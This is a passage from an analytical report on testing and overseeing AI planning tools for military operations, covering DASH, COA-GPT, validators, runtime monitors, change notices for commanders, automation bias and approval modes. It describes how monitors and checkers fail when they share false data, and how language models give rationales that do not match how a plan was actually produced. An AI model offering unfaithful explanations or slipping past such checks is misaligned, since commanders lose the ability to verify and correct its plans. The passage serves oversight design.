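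The people worked under worse conditions than usual. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also included investigating an unfamiliar electronic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. They had one hour and used unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the project, said people forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best software kept all of it.

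This is an advantage for software, because wars also involve unfamiliar problems and tired staff. But the comparison is between the best of several tools and people as a group, and the other tools' scores aren't in either account. One operator described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a good start that still needed work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

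DASH-3 also did little to settle the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. Ohlund reported that his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but this doesn't cover the infrared mistake, in which the software left out a relevant fact.

None of these accounts mentions a test with stale or false inputs. In a request for proposals listed on BidNet Direct, apparently for DASH-3, the Air Force wanted to measure missed opportunities, speed, errors, and the operator's confidence in the answer, and planned to assess the software's correctness, completeness and ease of use. A tool that does well on all of these with accurate inputs can still fail when the inputs are stale or false.

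The 97 per cent is therefore best read as a score for clean data. If one plan in five relied on a false report that ruined it, and the software could not detect this, about 78 per cent of its plans would work. The staff's rate would fall from 48 to about 38 per cent if they also missed the false reports. Experienced people might catch some, but DASH-3 gives no evidence of how many.

### The experiments of 2026

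In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools into chains in an experiment called MASH. One tool identified what could be done about a target, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and a third built full courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that the tools in each chain came from different companies and that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

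Errors can build up in a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure falls to 73 per cent. A mistake by the first tool is also hard to find later, because the others may produce a valid attack on the wrong object.

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes operators who tested the tools' reasoning and passed their criticisms to developers sitting behind them. The laboratory's lead for the experiment said the quality and number of plans rose remarkably in the second week. One captain said his team used to take 50 minutes to an hour to do one task, and could do five or six in that time with the tool.

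This is a good way to improve software but a weaker way to test it, because the operators who judged the tools had also helped shape them. Henley's article does not give the percentage of plans that were viable, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way.

Another DASH took place in July. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the experiment, and that the laboratory's software compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Changing the rules midway is a useful test of replanning because a plan that was lawful at the start may have to change at once. But these were genuine changes from a trusted source, so they did not test the response to a forged order.

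### Thunderforge's 36 per cent

Scale AI claims that its agents cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. It makes the claim in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored Defense One web page that offers an e-book for download. The page advertises results from Thunderforge, the Defense Innovation Unit's planning project, at the Indo-Pacific and European commands.

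This figure comes from a supplier's advertisement. The page doesn't describe the planning tasks, the staff or the comparison method, and it gives no measure of the plans' quality. A 36 per cent saving would cut 100 hours of planning to 64, but if staff then needed 20 more hours to check unfamiliar output, the saving would be 16 per cent.

### COA-GPT in a game and in the field

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe much more fully how they tested their Army research system. The system gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo language model a mission, a terrain description, short extracts from military doctrine, and every unit's type and position. The model returned a plan with one command for each friendly unit, and a person could ask for changes in ordinary language before approving it.

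Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A friendly force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The score rose by ten points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly loss or retreat across a bridge.

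Without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored earlier AI methods on average. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 per cent lower than a human expert, but COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier methods. One likely reason is that it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could keep issuing commands throughout the battle.

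The game also supplied the exact position of every unit on both sides, so the plan was not tested against false reports. Nor did the enemy adapt, since its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The human feedback was the same two instructions every time, one of which was to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft. This showed that the model could follow corrections, but it didn't test whether a reviewer could find a mistake.

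The Army took COA-GPT to a much larger experiment, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the Army, leaders can direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings about what the leaders want. The system's parts are interchangeable, so researchers can test a new model without rebuilding the rest. The Army calls COA-GPT an experimental testbed, and its account includes no figures for the quality of the system's plans at Fort Irwin.

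### Generate and check

A language model can write a fluent plan that breaks a basic rule. In a generate-and-check design, a separate program tests each plan and rejects invalid ones. It can return the error, such as "unit 7 has no command", to the model for another attempt. After a set number of failed attempts, the system stops and refers the problem to a person.

COA-GPT's published prompt allows two commands, one for moving and attacking and one for engaging a particular enemy. But the prompt's sample answer uses a third command, "move_unit", and puts an infantry unit's identification number in the order for an aviation unit. A short program could catch both errors by checking each command against the permitted list and each identification number against the list of units.

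The prompt also requires an explanation of why the plan is feasible and suitable. The explanation may help a reader, but it can contain the same mistake as the plan. For this reason, Corrêa and colleagues used a separate validator when they tested language models on planning problems.

Repeated attempts can make a mediocre plan generator look reliable. If each proposal has a 70 per cent chance of being valid and the attempts are independent, three attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one valid plan. But a model may misinterpret the mission in the same way each time, in which case further attempts help much less.

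Filtering also changes which errors remain. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals contain a serious error, and the checker's rules cover 24 of those. It passes the other 76 plans, of which six, or about 8 per cent, are wrong. All six involve something missing from the rules. Human reviewers can therefore do more good by looking for facts the checker ignores, such as the weather in DASH-2, than by repeating the battery calculation. According to War on the Rocks, this may get harder as models improve, because more coherent output can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning.

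### Runtime monitors and fallback plans

A valid plan can go wrong after release, so some systems keep checking during the mission. A runtime monitor compares the vehicle's condition with a short list of limits, such as the battery charge needed to get home. If the vehicle is about to cross a limit, the monitor switches it to a simple fallback plan that staff have checked in advance. A common version of this design is the Simplex architecture.

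The monitor has to switch to the fallback while it is still possible. Suppose the drone is flying directly away from its base. Each minute of flight uses one minute of battery and adds one minute to the return flight, so the spare battery shrinks by two minutes. If the monitor checks once a minute, it has to send the drone home while at least two minutes remain beyond the normal reserve. Waiting until the reserve is in danger may be too late.

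A monitor of this kind is easier to trust than the planner because it does much less. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Ryan Tseng, president of the drone software company Shield AI, said at an Air & Space Forces Association conference that an aircraft's flight and other critical systems should be separate from language models and very complex autonomy. With that separation, a bad suggestion from the model can't directly disable the controls.

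Fallback plans also depend on data. "Fly home by GPS" is a poor response to suspected GPS spoofing, and a return route that staff checked at 09:00 may be dangerous by 10:00 if an air-defence vehicle has moved. Designers need different fallbacks for different failures, such as steering by motion sensors when satellite positions look false or landing at a nearer site when the battery is low. An enemy may also try to trigger the fallback so that the drone goes home before it takes its photographs.

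The simplest fallback for a headquarters is a staff that can plan without the software. War on the Rocks points out that people who stop practising may lose this ability and be unable to plan when the network fails or the data become unreliable.

Another kind of monitor checks the planner's model for errors. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) use a system called HYDRA in simulated missions where aircraft attack ground targets defended by missiles. They argue that replanning fails repeatedly when the world changes in a way the model doesn't include, because every new plan uses the same outdated model.

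After each simulated battle, HYDRA measures how far the observed sequence of events is from the one its model predicted. If this distance exceeds a threshold, HYDRA adjusts the model's values in small steps until the predictions fit better. For example, if a missile hits an aircraft at 25 km and the model gives a range of 20 km, HYDRA could raise the range. Chao and colleagues report that the simulators' standard planners failed completely when the simulation changed in ways like this.

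The correction comes after the battle, so it helps the next mission but not the aircraft that has just been hit. HYDRA can change only the parts of the model that its designers made adjustable. It also assumes the observations are accurate, so an enemy who planted false ones could lead it to replace a correct value with a wrong one.

### When planner and checker share false data

These designs don't help if the checker uses the same false record as the planner, as happened in the river example. If one plan in five relies on a false position for the air-defence vehicle, about one in five of the validated plans will too.

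Optimisation can cause plans to rest on false reports more often than the number of false reports would suggest, especially when those reports make an option look better than it is. If a hostile vehicle guards the shortest road and a false report places it elsewhere, that road looks both short and safe, so a planner that compares ten routes will tend to choose it.

A runtime monitor has the same weakness. If spoofing shifts the drone's satellite position by 3 km and the monitor uses that position, the drone appears to be on its planned route and the monitor does not correct its course. Two programs written by different companies would both make this mistake if they used the same position data.

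The checker needs information that the planner didn't use. For the drone's position, this could come from motion sensors or camera images. For a fixed target, it could be a recent satellite image, which might have exposed the wrong classification at Minab. As with confirming reports, the checker's information has to come from a different original observation than the planner's.

Software can also test how much a plan depends on each source by removing one source at a time, rebuilding the operating picture, and validating the plan again. If the northern route passes only when one scout's report is included, the reviewer knows which report to question. When a sighting is old, the software can instead test the plan against many positions the air-defence vehicle could have reached since then. A plan that works for 95 per cent of those positions is much safer than one that works for 40 per cent,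 although both pass if the vehicle is still where the map shows it.

### Testing the whole loop

Separate tests of the planner, validator and monitor won't show how they behave together when the data are wrong. For that, testers need a simulator or exercise that records the true situation, and a program that alters reports on their way into the operating picture. They can run a mission with clean data, then repeat it with the same weather and enemy plan but with altered reports. The river mission could include these faults:

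| Fault | What the testers do | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold the scout's report for 5, 20 or 40 minutes | Use the time of observation and allow for movement since then |
| Missing data | Block every message sent from near the air-defence vehicle | Treat the silent area as unknown |
| Conflict | Report the same vehicle at both bridges at once | Keep both positions possible and send a sensor to look |
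| False data | Report the vehicle at A when it is at B | Seek independent confirmation before flying to B |

Scorers must judge a mission's success against the true situation, because a false report in the operating picture can mislead them as well as the planner. Testers can run the validator twice on every released plan, once against the picture and once against the true record. If a plan fails against the picture, the checks missed a planning error, but if it fails only against the true record, the error is in the data.

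Testers should also count plan changes and compare them with the clean run, since false reports may cause repeated changes even when the mission succeeds. They can measure recovery time from the start of the fault to the release of the first plan that is valid in the true situation. If a false report arrives at 09:50 and the first valid plan is released at 10:02, recovery takes 12 minutes, which is too long for a drone with a safety margin of 7.5 minutes.

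These measures need to be read together, because a system that cancels every mission produces no invalid plans and no churning. Testers should therefore include true but surprising reports, such as a sighting on an unexpected road, to measure how often the defences reject good information.

Testers need about 200 independent runs with clean data and 200 with altered data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mission success from 90 to 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Live exercises can't provide that many, so most of the runs have to be simulated. Live exercises are better for finding out how staff respond, particularly if nobody tells them which reports are false. Some tests should also use a human opponent who knows the system's rules, because testing with random errors won't show whether an opponent could exploit a holding time or a predictable fallback.

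Parts of such a test already exist. *DASH* (2025), a research paper unrelated to the Air Force series, simulates a surveillance mission by a team of ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst, in which an attacker may control some of the team. The simulation uses bait to expose compromised members, and measures mission success, cost and detection under different levels of attack. SABER, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses.

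The Army has stress-tested its NGC2 software at a much larger scale. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used it in an exercise with cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats (U.S. Army, 2026). Project Convergence followed in July with more than 9,700 participants. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that organisers allowed more "free play" because strictly controlled experiments hadn't always shown whether a system could withstand combat. Free play can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it also makes a lost mission harder to trace to one false report.

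The July exercise also used simulated units to send realistic messages through the network, and staff could increase the traffic as needed. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that more than 100 assessors collected the results. Heavy traffic tests whether the network and software can keep up, but it doesn't by itself test what the software does when some messages are late or false. The Army was still developing better simulations of interrupted and limited connections. Lt. Col. Charles Timm, who led the simulation team, hoped to have a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, including jamming and cyber attacks, ready for the next experiment.

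## Showing commanders what changed and why

A change that passes the software's checks usually still goes to a person for approval. If the reviewer sees only a new route on a map, they can't tell which report caused the change or how old that report is. In the river example, the officer who approved the flight to bridge B had a clear map, but it didn't show that the sighting that prompted the flight was forty minutes old.

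### The change notice

A change notice summarises one proposed change for the person reviewing it. It should start with the differences from the current plan, because the reviewer has normally checked the rest already. Saetti and Scala point out that validating a plan can take people considerable effort, and a list of differences saves them from repeating it. The notice should describe each difference, because a plan distance of 4 doesn't identify the four changes.

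The notice should also include the report that triggered the change, with its age and source, and the new plan's other assumptions, which may rest on different reports. The sighting at bridge A triggers the replanning, but sending the drone to B first also assumes that B is clear, and the last report on B may be much older. Finally, the notice should include the best alternative and the likely result of changing nothing. Without that result, the reviewer can't easily tell an urgent change from a small improvement.

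At 09:50, the notice for the drone might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Photograph B at 10:05 and A at 10:25, instead of A at 10:00 and B at 10:20. Both photographs still arrive by 10:45. |
| Triggering report | A scout saw the air-defence vehicle beside bridge A. |
| Age and provenance | Arrived by relay at 09:50. Time of observation missing. One scout, no independent confirmation. |
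| Assumptions | The vehicle is still at A. Bridge B is clear, though nobody has looked since 09:00. |
| Reversal point | The change stops being worthwhile if the sighting is more than about 31 minutes old. |
| Best alternative | Hold for five minutes while the scout confirms the time and place. Both photographs can still arrive by 10:45. |
| If nothing changes | The drone reaches A at 10:00 and will probably be lost if the vehicle is still there. |

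The officer can see that the time of observation is missing and that the limit is 31 minutes, so the obvious step is to ask the scout when he made the observation. The scout's answer, 09:10, is enough to reject the change as proposed. This works only if the software leaves the time of observation blank when it doesn't have one. If it fills in the time of arrival instead, the notice will look complete and the officer will have no reason to call.

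### Why B first and not A first?

Reviewers often want to know why the planner chose one option over another they had in mind. A contrastive explanation answers this by comparing the two. The reviewer names the alternative, such as photographing A first. The software then adds it to the problem as a constraint, plans again and shows how the results differ. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the software can show which limit rules it out, such as the battery.

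Suppose the vehicle stays where it is and always shoots down a drone that flies to the same bridge, and the drone transmits each photograph as soon as it takes it. The chance of getting at least one photograph is then the chance that the vehicle is not at the first bridge. With the half-life figures used earlier, and invented probabilities of 5 and 10 per cent that the vehicle is at B, the comparison is:

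| How the software dates the sighting | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50, when it arrived | 5% | 95% |
| 09:10, when the scout saw the vehicle | 85% | 90% |

The explanation has the same form in both rows, but correcting the date cuts the advantage from 90 percentage points to 5. A contrastive explanation compares plans within the operating picture, so it can't show that the picture is wrong. It can still help a reviewer find the mistake, because a 90-point advantage that depends on a single sighting is a good reason to check that sighting.

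Almost any plan looks good next to a bad one, so the software should compare its recommendation with the strongest alternative it found and let the reviewer add others. Here the strongest alternative may be to wait for the scout's answer, and comparing only A first with B first would omit that option.

### How far an input can move

A sensitivity display shows how much an input would have to change to alter the recommendation. For the northern and southern routes discussed earlier, it would show that the northern route is better until the chance of a wrong report reaches about 29 per cent.

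For the two bridges, suppose the commander considers disrupting the convoy as bad as losing 10 points of mission success. Changing the order is worthwhile only if the vehicle is more than 10 points likelier to be at A than at B. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it is at B, the chance that it is at A must be above 20 per cent. The sighting has a half-life of ten minutes, so it stops supporting a chance that high after about 31 minutes, the reversal point in the notice.

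Most displays of this kind vary one input at a time, which can make a recommendation look safer than it is. Suppose the software assumes that the sighting is 20 minutes old and that the vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being at B. Changing the age to 25 minutes doesn't alter the recommendation, and neither does changing the chance to 16 per cent. Changing both reduces the difference between the bridges to 9 points and reverses the recommendation. The software can search for the smallest combination of changes that would reverse the plan and show that instead, though the search takes longer and the result is harder to read.

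A margin can be wide even when the input is unreliable. A forged sighting dated 09:49 would produce a very wide margin, so the display should show the reversal point beside the input's provenance, as the notice does.

Reversal points also differ from the confidence scores many systems already show, such as "85 per cent confident", because they give the reviewer a specific fact to check. The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* gave people an automated adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. Showing them how the adviser had made its calculations improved their decisions, but showing them its confidence did not. The experiment didn't test reversal points.

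### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can produce a fluent rationale for any plan, but that rationale may not describe the calculation that led to the plan. A model generates text piece by piece, based on the text it already has. If someone asks for reasons after the plan is finished, the model produces reasons that fit the plan and the orders, whether or not they match that calculation.

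The gap is wider when another program did the planning. Suppose an optimiser put bridge B first because a data file had the wrong wind speed for the route to bridge A. A language model given the inputs and the finished plan, but not the optimiser's search, may generate the explanation that going to B first avoids the air-defence vehicle. This is plausible, so the officer checks the sighting of the vehicle but doesn't check the wind speed.

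Some models write out their reasoning before they produce the plan. This text becomes part of the model's input and can influence the plan, so it is somewhat better evidence of why the model chose that plan than an explanation added afterwards. But it can omit a factor that affected the result, and the final plan may not follow from it.

Staff can test a stated reason by removing it from the inputs and running the planner again. If the rationale cites cloud over bridge A and the plan changes when they delete the cloud, the cloud mattered. If the plan stays the same, either the cloud played no part or another reason was sufficient on its own. With a language model, they need to run the planner several times both with and without the cloud, because its output can vary even when the input stays the same.

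Links to source records are stronger evidence because the reviewer can open them. If "vehicle at A" links to the scout's original message, the officer can find the time, 09:10, even if the merging software lost it. A program should attach the links as it builds the operating picture, because a language model that adds them later can pair a real message with a claim the message doesn't support.

Replaying a planner run provides another kind of evidence. The system stores the operating picture from 09:50, the goals, the limits, the software version, the settings and the starting number for any random choices. An engineer can then reproduce the plan and vary one input at a time. Optimisers that stop after a fixed number of seconds may return a different plan on a slower computer, so the record should include how far the search got. A language model on a supplier's servers is harder to replay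 because the supplier may update or withdraw it, so the system should at least keep the full input, the output and the model's version.

Replaying the run shows how the plan followed from the recorded inputs, not whether those inputs were true.

Language models can still make notices easier to read. The planner can fill in the times, places and sources as fixed fields, and the model can turn them into sentences. A simple program can then check that every number and name in the text matches a field, and show the fields instead if any doesn't.

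### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Researchers call this kind of information "transparency", and several groups have tested how it affects people who control unmanned vehicles. Many of them use a three-level model that covers what the software intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that outcome is.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had students direct several types of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans, ranked first and second. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. The first level showed only the basic plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, and the third added uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

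Outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong in three of every eight missions. The students received that information in separate messages, so they could compare it with the agent's reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review, reports that they correctly accepted good advice 87 per cent of the time when the agent gave its reasons, about 11 percentage points more than when it showed only the plan. The rate was 89 per cent when the agent also showed its uncertainty.

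The students also became better at telling good advice from bad, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews this experiment and a replication by Stowers and colleagues. Workload and response time did not increase in the original experiment. In the replication, performance was again best with the most information and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond.

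The newest experiments come from the University of Western Australia. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another to choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and on conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition or miscalculated that condition's effect.

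The low level of information showed the weight the adviser gave each factor. The high level added its scores for both vehicles and the conditions it had included. In a third arrangement, the students could choose the level for each mission.

In the first experiment, the high level raised correct acceptance from 88 to 92 per cent. It did not significantly change correct rejection, meaning the share of bad recommendations that the students turned down. The second experiment had the same pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones from the same group. The table shows the effect of more information:

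| Experiment | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Workload | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | Higher | No increase | No increase |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first | Higher | No clear change | Not measured separately | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Faster |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, pooled | Higher | No clear change | Lower | Faster |

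The results on rejection may differ because the two studies used different types of error. In the 2016 experiment, the students could notice that the agent's reasons didn't account for a message they had just read. In the Australian task, participants had to find a missing or wrong number in the adviser's calculation. If this explains the difference, a change notice will help most when the reviewer has information that the planner lacks, such as that the convoy has turned back.

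Letting people choose how much to see did not improve their decisions. On average they selected the high level on only 41 per cent of missions, even though it added no waiting time, and in the second experiment nearly a quarter never selected it. They chose it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for those with a larger penalty for mistakes. A notice should therefore show the age and source of a report from the start, because many reviewers won't press a button to see them, even when the stakes are high.

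### When more detail makes review worse

More information can also slow people down. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested 142 students on a similar task. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds without extra information and 17.8 seconds with it.

The amount of detail wasn't the main cause. Students who saw only the final scores took 19.9 seconds, while those who also saw how the software had calculated each score took 15.7 and reported a lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues think the simple symbols in the more detailed display made it quick to read. A reviewer who sees a score without its inputs may have to recalculate it, so a notice that gives only "risk: 0.62" could take longer to check than one that lists the sighting, its age and the distance.

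Showing a report's age can backfire if the reviewer doesn't know how to interpret it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the report's age, such as one hour.

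When participants had no other information about the suggested route, seeing the reason made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Participants who also saw the report's age performed about as badly as those who saw no reason, yet they reported more trust in the agent than those who saw only the reason. The age was ambiguous, since an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog had cleared or that it had spread.

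This is a strong reason to explain what the age means, but a weak reason to hide it. The reviewer has to work out the consequences of "Forty minutes old", while "Seen at 09:10, could have driven 27 km since, bridge B is within reach" shows how the age affects the decision. The experiment didn't test wording like this, so designers would have to try it with real users.

In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the agent's reasons had little effect on how readily they accepted bad advice. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. For the drone, that could mean showing the latest observations of both bridges, not only the one that triggered the change.

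### Automation bias

Tatasciore and colleagues quote an older definition of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In their pooled results, more information made people more inclined to agree with the adviser. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also cites earlier research in which this tendency made people's use of the advice less accurate overall.

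The effect of this bias depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the adviser is right eight times in ten, raising acceptance of good advice from 88 to 92 per cent produces about three more correct decisions per hundred. If planted data reduce good advice to four cases in ten, the gain is less than two. If the extra detail also made people 5 percentage points less likely to reject bad advice, a figure invented for this example, there would be about two more correct decisions per hundred with the reliable adviser and about one fewer with planted data. An explanation that helps in peacetime tests could therefore make decisions worse against an enemy who plants data.

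Advice can also draw attention away from other information on the screen. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators controlling a team of drones followed a software agent's recommendations in most instances, and preferred to handle the alerts it presented over alerts that appeared elsewhere. They estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent, compared with 6.8 without it. If a report that contradicts the plan appears outside the change notice, a busy reviewer may not get to it, so the software should put the strongest contrary evidence in the notice.

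Removing the recommendation would reduce the temptation to agree with it, but could also make decisions slower and less accurate. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students were slightly better at spotting inaccurate information without a recommendation (94 per cent) than with one (93 per cent). But recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85 to 89 per cent and made correct decisions faster. The adviser was right 82.5 per cent of the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether its recommendations would still help if most of them rested on false data.

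There is little direct evidence about commanders. The Australian experiments used students with a few hours of practice, and Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that experts may behave differently. Real reviewers also have other work to do, and earlier studies suggest that transparency doesn't make up for competing tasks or severe time pressure. Before the Minab strike, according to unnamed officials, commanders set aside warnings that the data were old, so showing a report's age in a notice doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

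Training may reduce automation bias. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends simulation-based planning exercises with compulsory periods of reflection for this purpose. Trainers could include change notices that they know to be wrong, such as one based on a forty-minute-old sighting, and measure how many the officers reject. They should score these separately from the sound notices, because if 80 per cent of all notices are sound, an officer who approves every one without reading it will be right 80 per cent of the time.

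## Approving, overriding and halting replanning

A clear change notice helps only if someone reads it in time. If the planner proposes a new route at 09:50 and the officer opens the notice at 09:58, the outcome depends on what the system did in those eight minutes. Designers have to decide in advance what the system does until the officer reads the notice, what the officer can do after disagreeing with the planner, and how staff can undo a change already under way.

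### Three approval modes

Approval by consent requires a person to accept a change before it takes effect. Approval by exception lets a change take effect unless a person vetoes it within a set time. A commander can also authorise the system in advance to make certain changes by itself within stated limits. For example, the drone might be allowed to swap the order of the two photographs or arrive ten minutes late, but not to go within 5 km of the air-defence vehicle's range.

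| Mode | Commander is busy | Commander is absent | Drone is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The current plan continues while the proposal gets older | Nothing changes until a deputy takes over | Nothing changes, however bad the current plan becomes |
| Exception | Changes take effect unread | Every change takes effect | Every change takes effect if the drone runs the timer, and none if headquarters does |
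| Authority in advance | Minor changes go ahead and major ones wait | Minor changes go ahead and major ones wait for a deputy | Minor changes go ahead and major ones are impossible |

Under consent, each proposal needs a deadline. If the drone must turn by 09:56 to photograph B first, accepting the proposal at 09:58 would send it along a route that starts from a position it has already left. The software should withdraw the proposal at 09:56 and calculate a new one.

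Under approval by exception, where a change takes effect unless an officer vetoes it, the length of the veto period determines how many changes the officer can review in time. Suppose the officer gets to each notice after two minutes on average, with exponentially distributed waits. A one-minute veto period lets the officer read only 39 per cent of notices before the changes take effect. Five minutes raises this to 92 per cent, but delays any change that nobody accepts early by five minutes. The timer should start when the notice appears on the officer's screen, because otherwise a change could take effect while its notice is stuck in a relay.

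Limits on advance authority should be measured from the last plan a person approved. If the drone may move its route by up to 2 km, and the limit applies to each change separately, ten changes could move the route 20 km without anyone's approval.

One system can use all three modes, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one detour in five is a mistake that wastes three minutes. Letting the drone make detours freely then wastes 0.6 minutes per detour on average, less than a two-minute wait for approval. But if 5 per cent of flights past the air-defence vehicle end in the loss of the drone, and staff consider that loss as bad as a 300-minute delay, the average harm per flight is equivalent to a 15-minute delay, and a person should approve the change first.

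### When nobody can reach the commander or the drone

When the commander is absent, the software should accept a deputy's approval. For instance, if the commander hasn't opened a notice within a minute, the software can send it to the deputy as well. Both may then answer, so the system needs a rule for conflicting replies, such as keeping the current plan until they agree. The deputy also needs a list of the limits already in force and the proposals awaiting a decision.

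*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and that most crash or drift off course when they lose it. A drone therefore needs some authority granted in advance to survive jamming.

Suppose the drone loses contact at 09:52, and its latest sighting of the air-defence vehicle is from 09:50. It can continue with its plan until 09:57:30, when the route's safety margin runs out. After that it needs permission, given before take-off, to hold, turn away or adopt a fallback plan. Strict approval by consent would keep it flying towards the bridge on an expired sighting.

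Losing contact with headquarters shouldn't give the drone more authority. If it may choose new destinations only when out of contact, an enemy can trigger that permission by jamming the link. The commander can instead set limits on replanning that apply whether or not the drone is in contact, and a time after which it may only follow the fallback plan.

### How many changes one person can check

A planner that issues a change every 30 seconds produces 120 an hour. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds for each can examine 40 in that time. After an hour, 80 changes are waiting, and if the reviewer takes them in order, the newest will wait about two more hours.

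A reviewer who always opens the newest notice avoids the queue, but the planner issues three more changes during each review, so the version the reviewer accepts is always outdated. The 80 unread changes never take effect under management by consent, which requires approval for each change, but all of them take effect under management by exception, which applies changes unless the reviewer vetoes them.

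Notices that arrive at random times bunch together, so they can queue even when their average number is within the reviewer's capacity. If each takes exactly 90 seconds to review and 36 arrive per hour, the average wait before the reviewer opens one is 6.75 minutes. At 30 per hour the wait is 2.25 minutes, and at 20 it is 45 seconds. A reviewer who must respond within a couple of minutes therefore needs a lot of idle time.

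The table compares five remedies for the original 120 changes an hour:

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | One notice covers five minutes of changes, so 12 arrive per hour | A change waits 2.5 minutes on average before anyone can see it |
| Ranking by consequence | The reviewer checks the 40 changes with the most at stake | 80 go unchecked, and the ranking may be wrong |
| Slower updates | A change every three minutes gives 20 per hour | The plan responds later to real events |
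| Delegation | The system makes 90 minor changes itself and submits 30 | Errors in the 90 may go unnoticed |
| More reviewers | Four people can check up to 160 per hour | They have to coordinate, and continuous cover in eight-hour shifts takes 12 people |

Batching works best when many changes cancel out. If the planner sends the drone to A, then B, then A again within five minutes, the combined notice shows no change. But a batch of ten changes that don't cancel out may take far longer than 90 seconds to read, and the reviewer needs a way to reject one without rejecting the rest.

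A more serious weakness of ranking is that the software estimates the consequences of each change from the operating picture, which may be wrong. If the picture places the air-defence vehicle at the wrong bridge, a flight towards the vehicle's real position may rank as a minor change. Reviewers can partly compensate by checking some low-ranked changes at random. If a tenth of those changes are harmful, a random check of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one harmful change. Delegation needs similar spot checks.

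Updating the plan less often does little harm when information also arrives slowly. If scouts report every ten minutes, a planner that runs every 30 seconds spends much of its time responding to noise.

Adding reviewers can create conflicts that none of them would create alone. Suppose one reviewer approves drone 1 leaving bridge A because drone 2 will replace it, while another rejects drone 2's move. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but neither drone photographs the bridge. The same person should review changes that depend on each other together.

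Combining remedies usually has fewer drawbacks than relying on one. For example, a planner that runs once a minute and delegates two thirds of its changes sends 20 notices an hour, which one person can handle.

### Experiments with replanning prompts

Few operators could plan for a whole fleet by hand. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2014) describes automated planners as critical for fleet planning because they allocate resources and plan routes faster than people. The operator then decides when to consider a new plan and whether to accept it.

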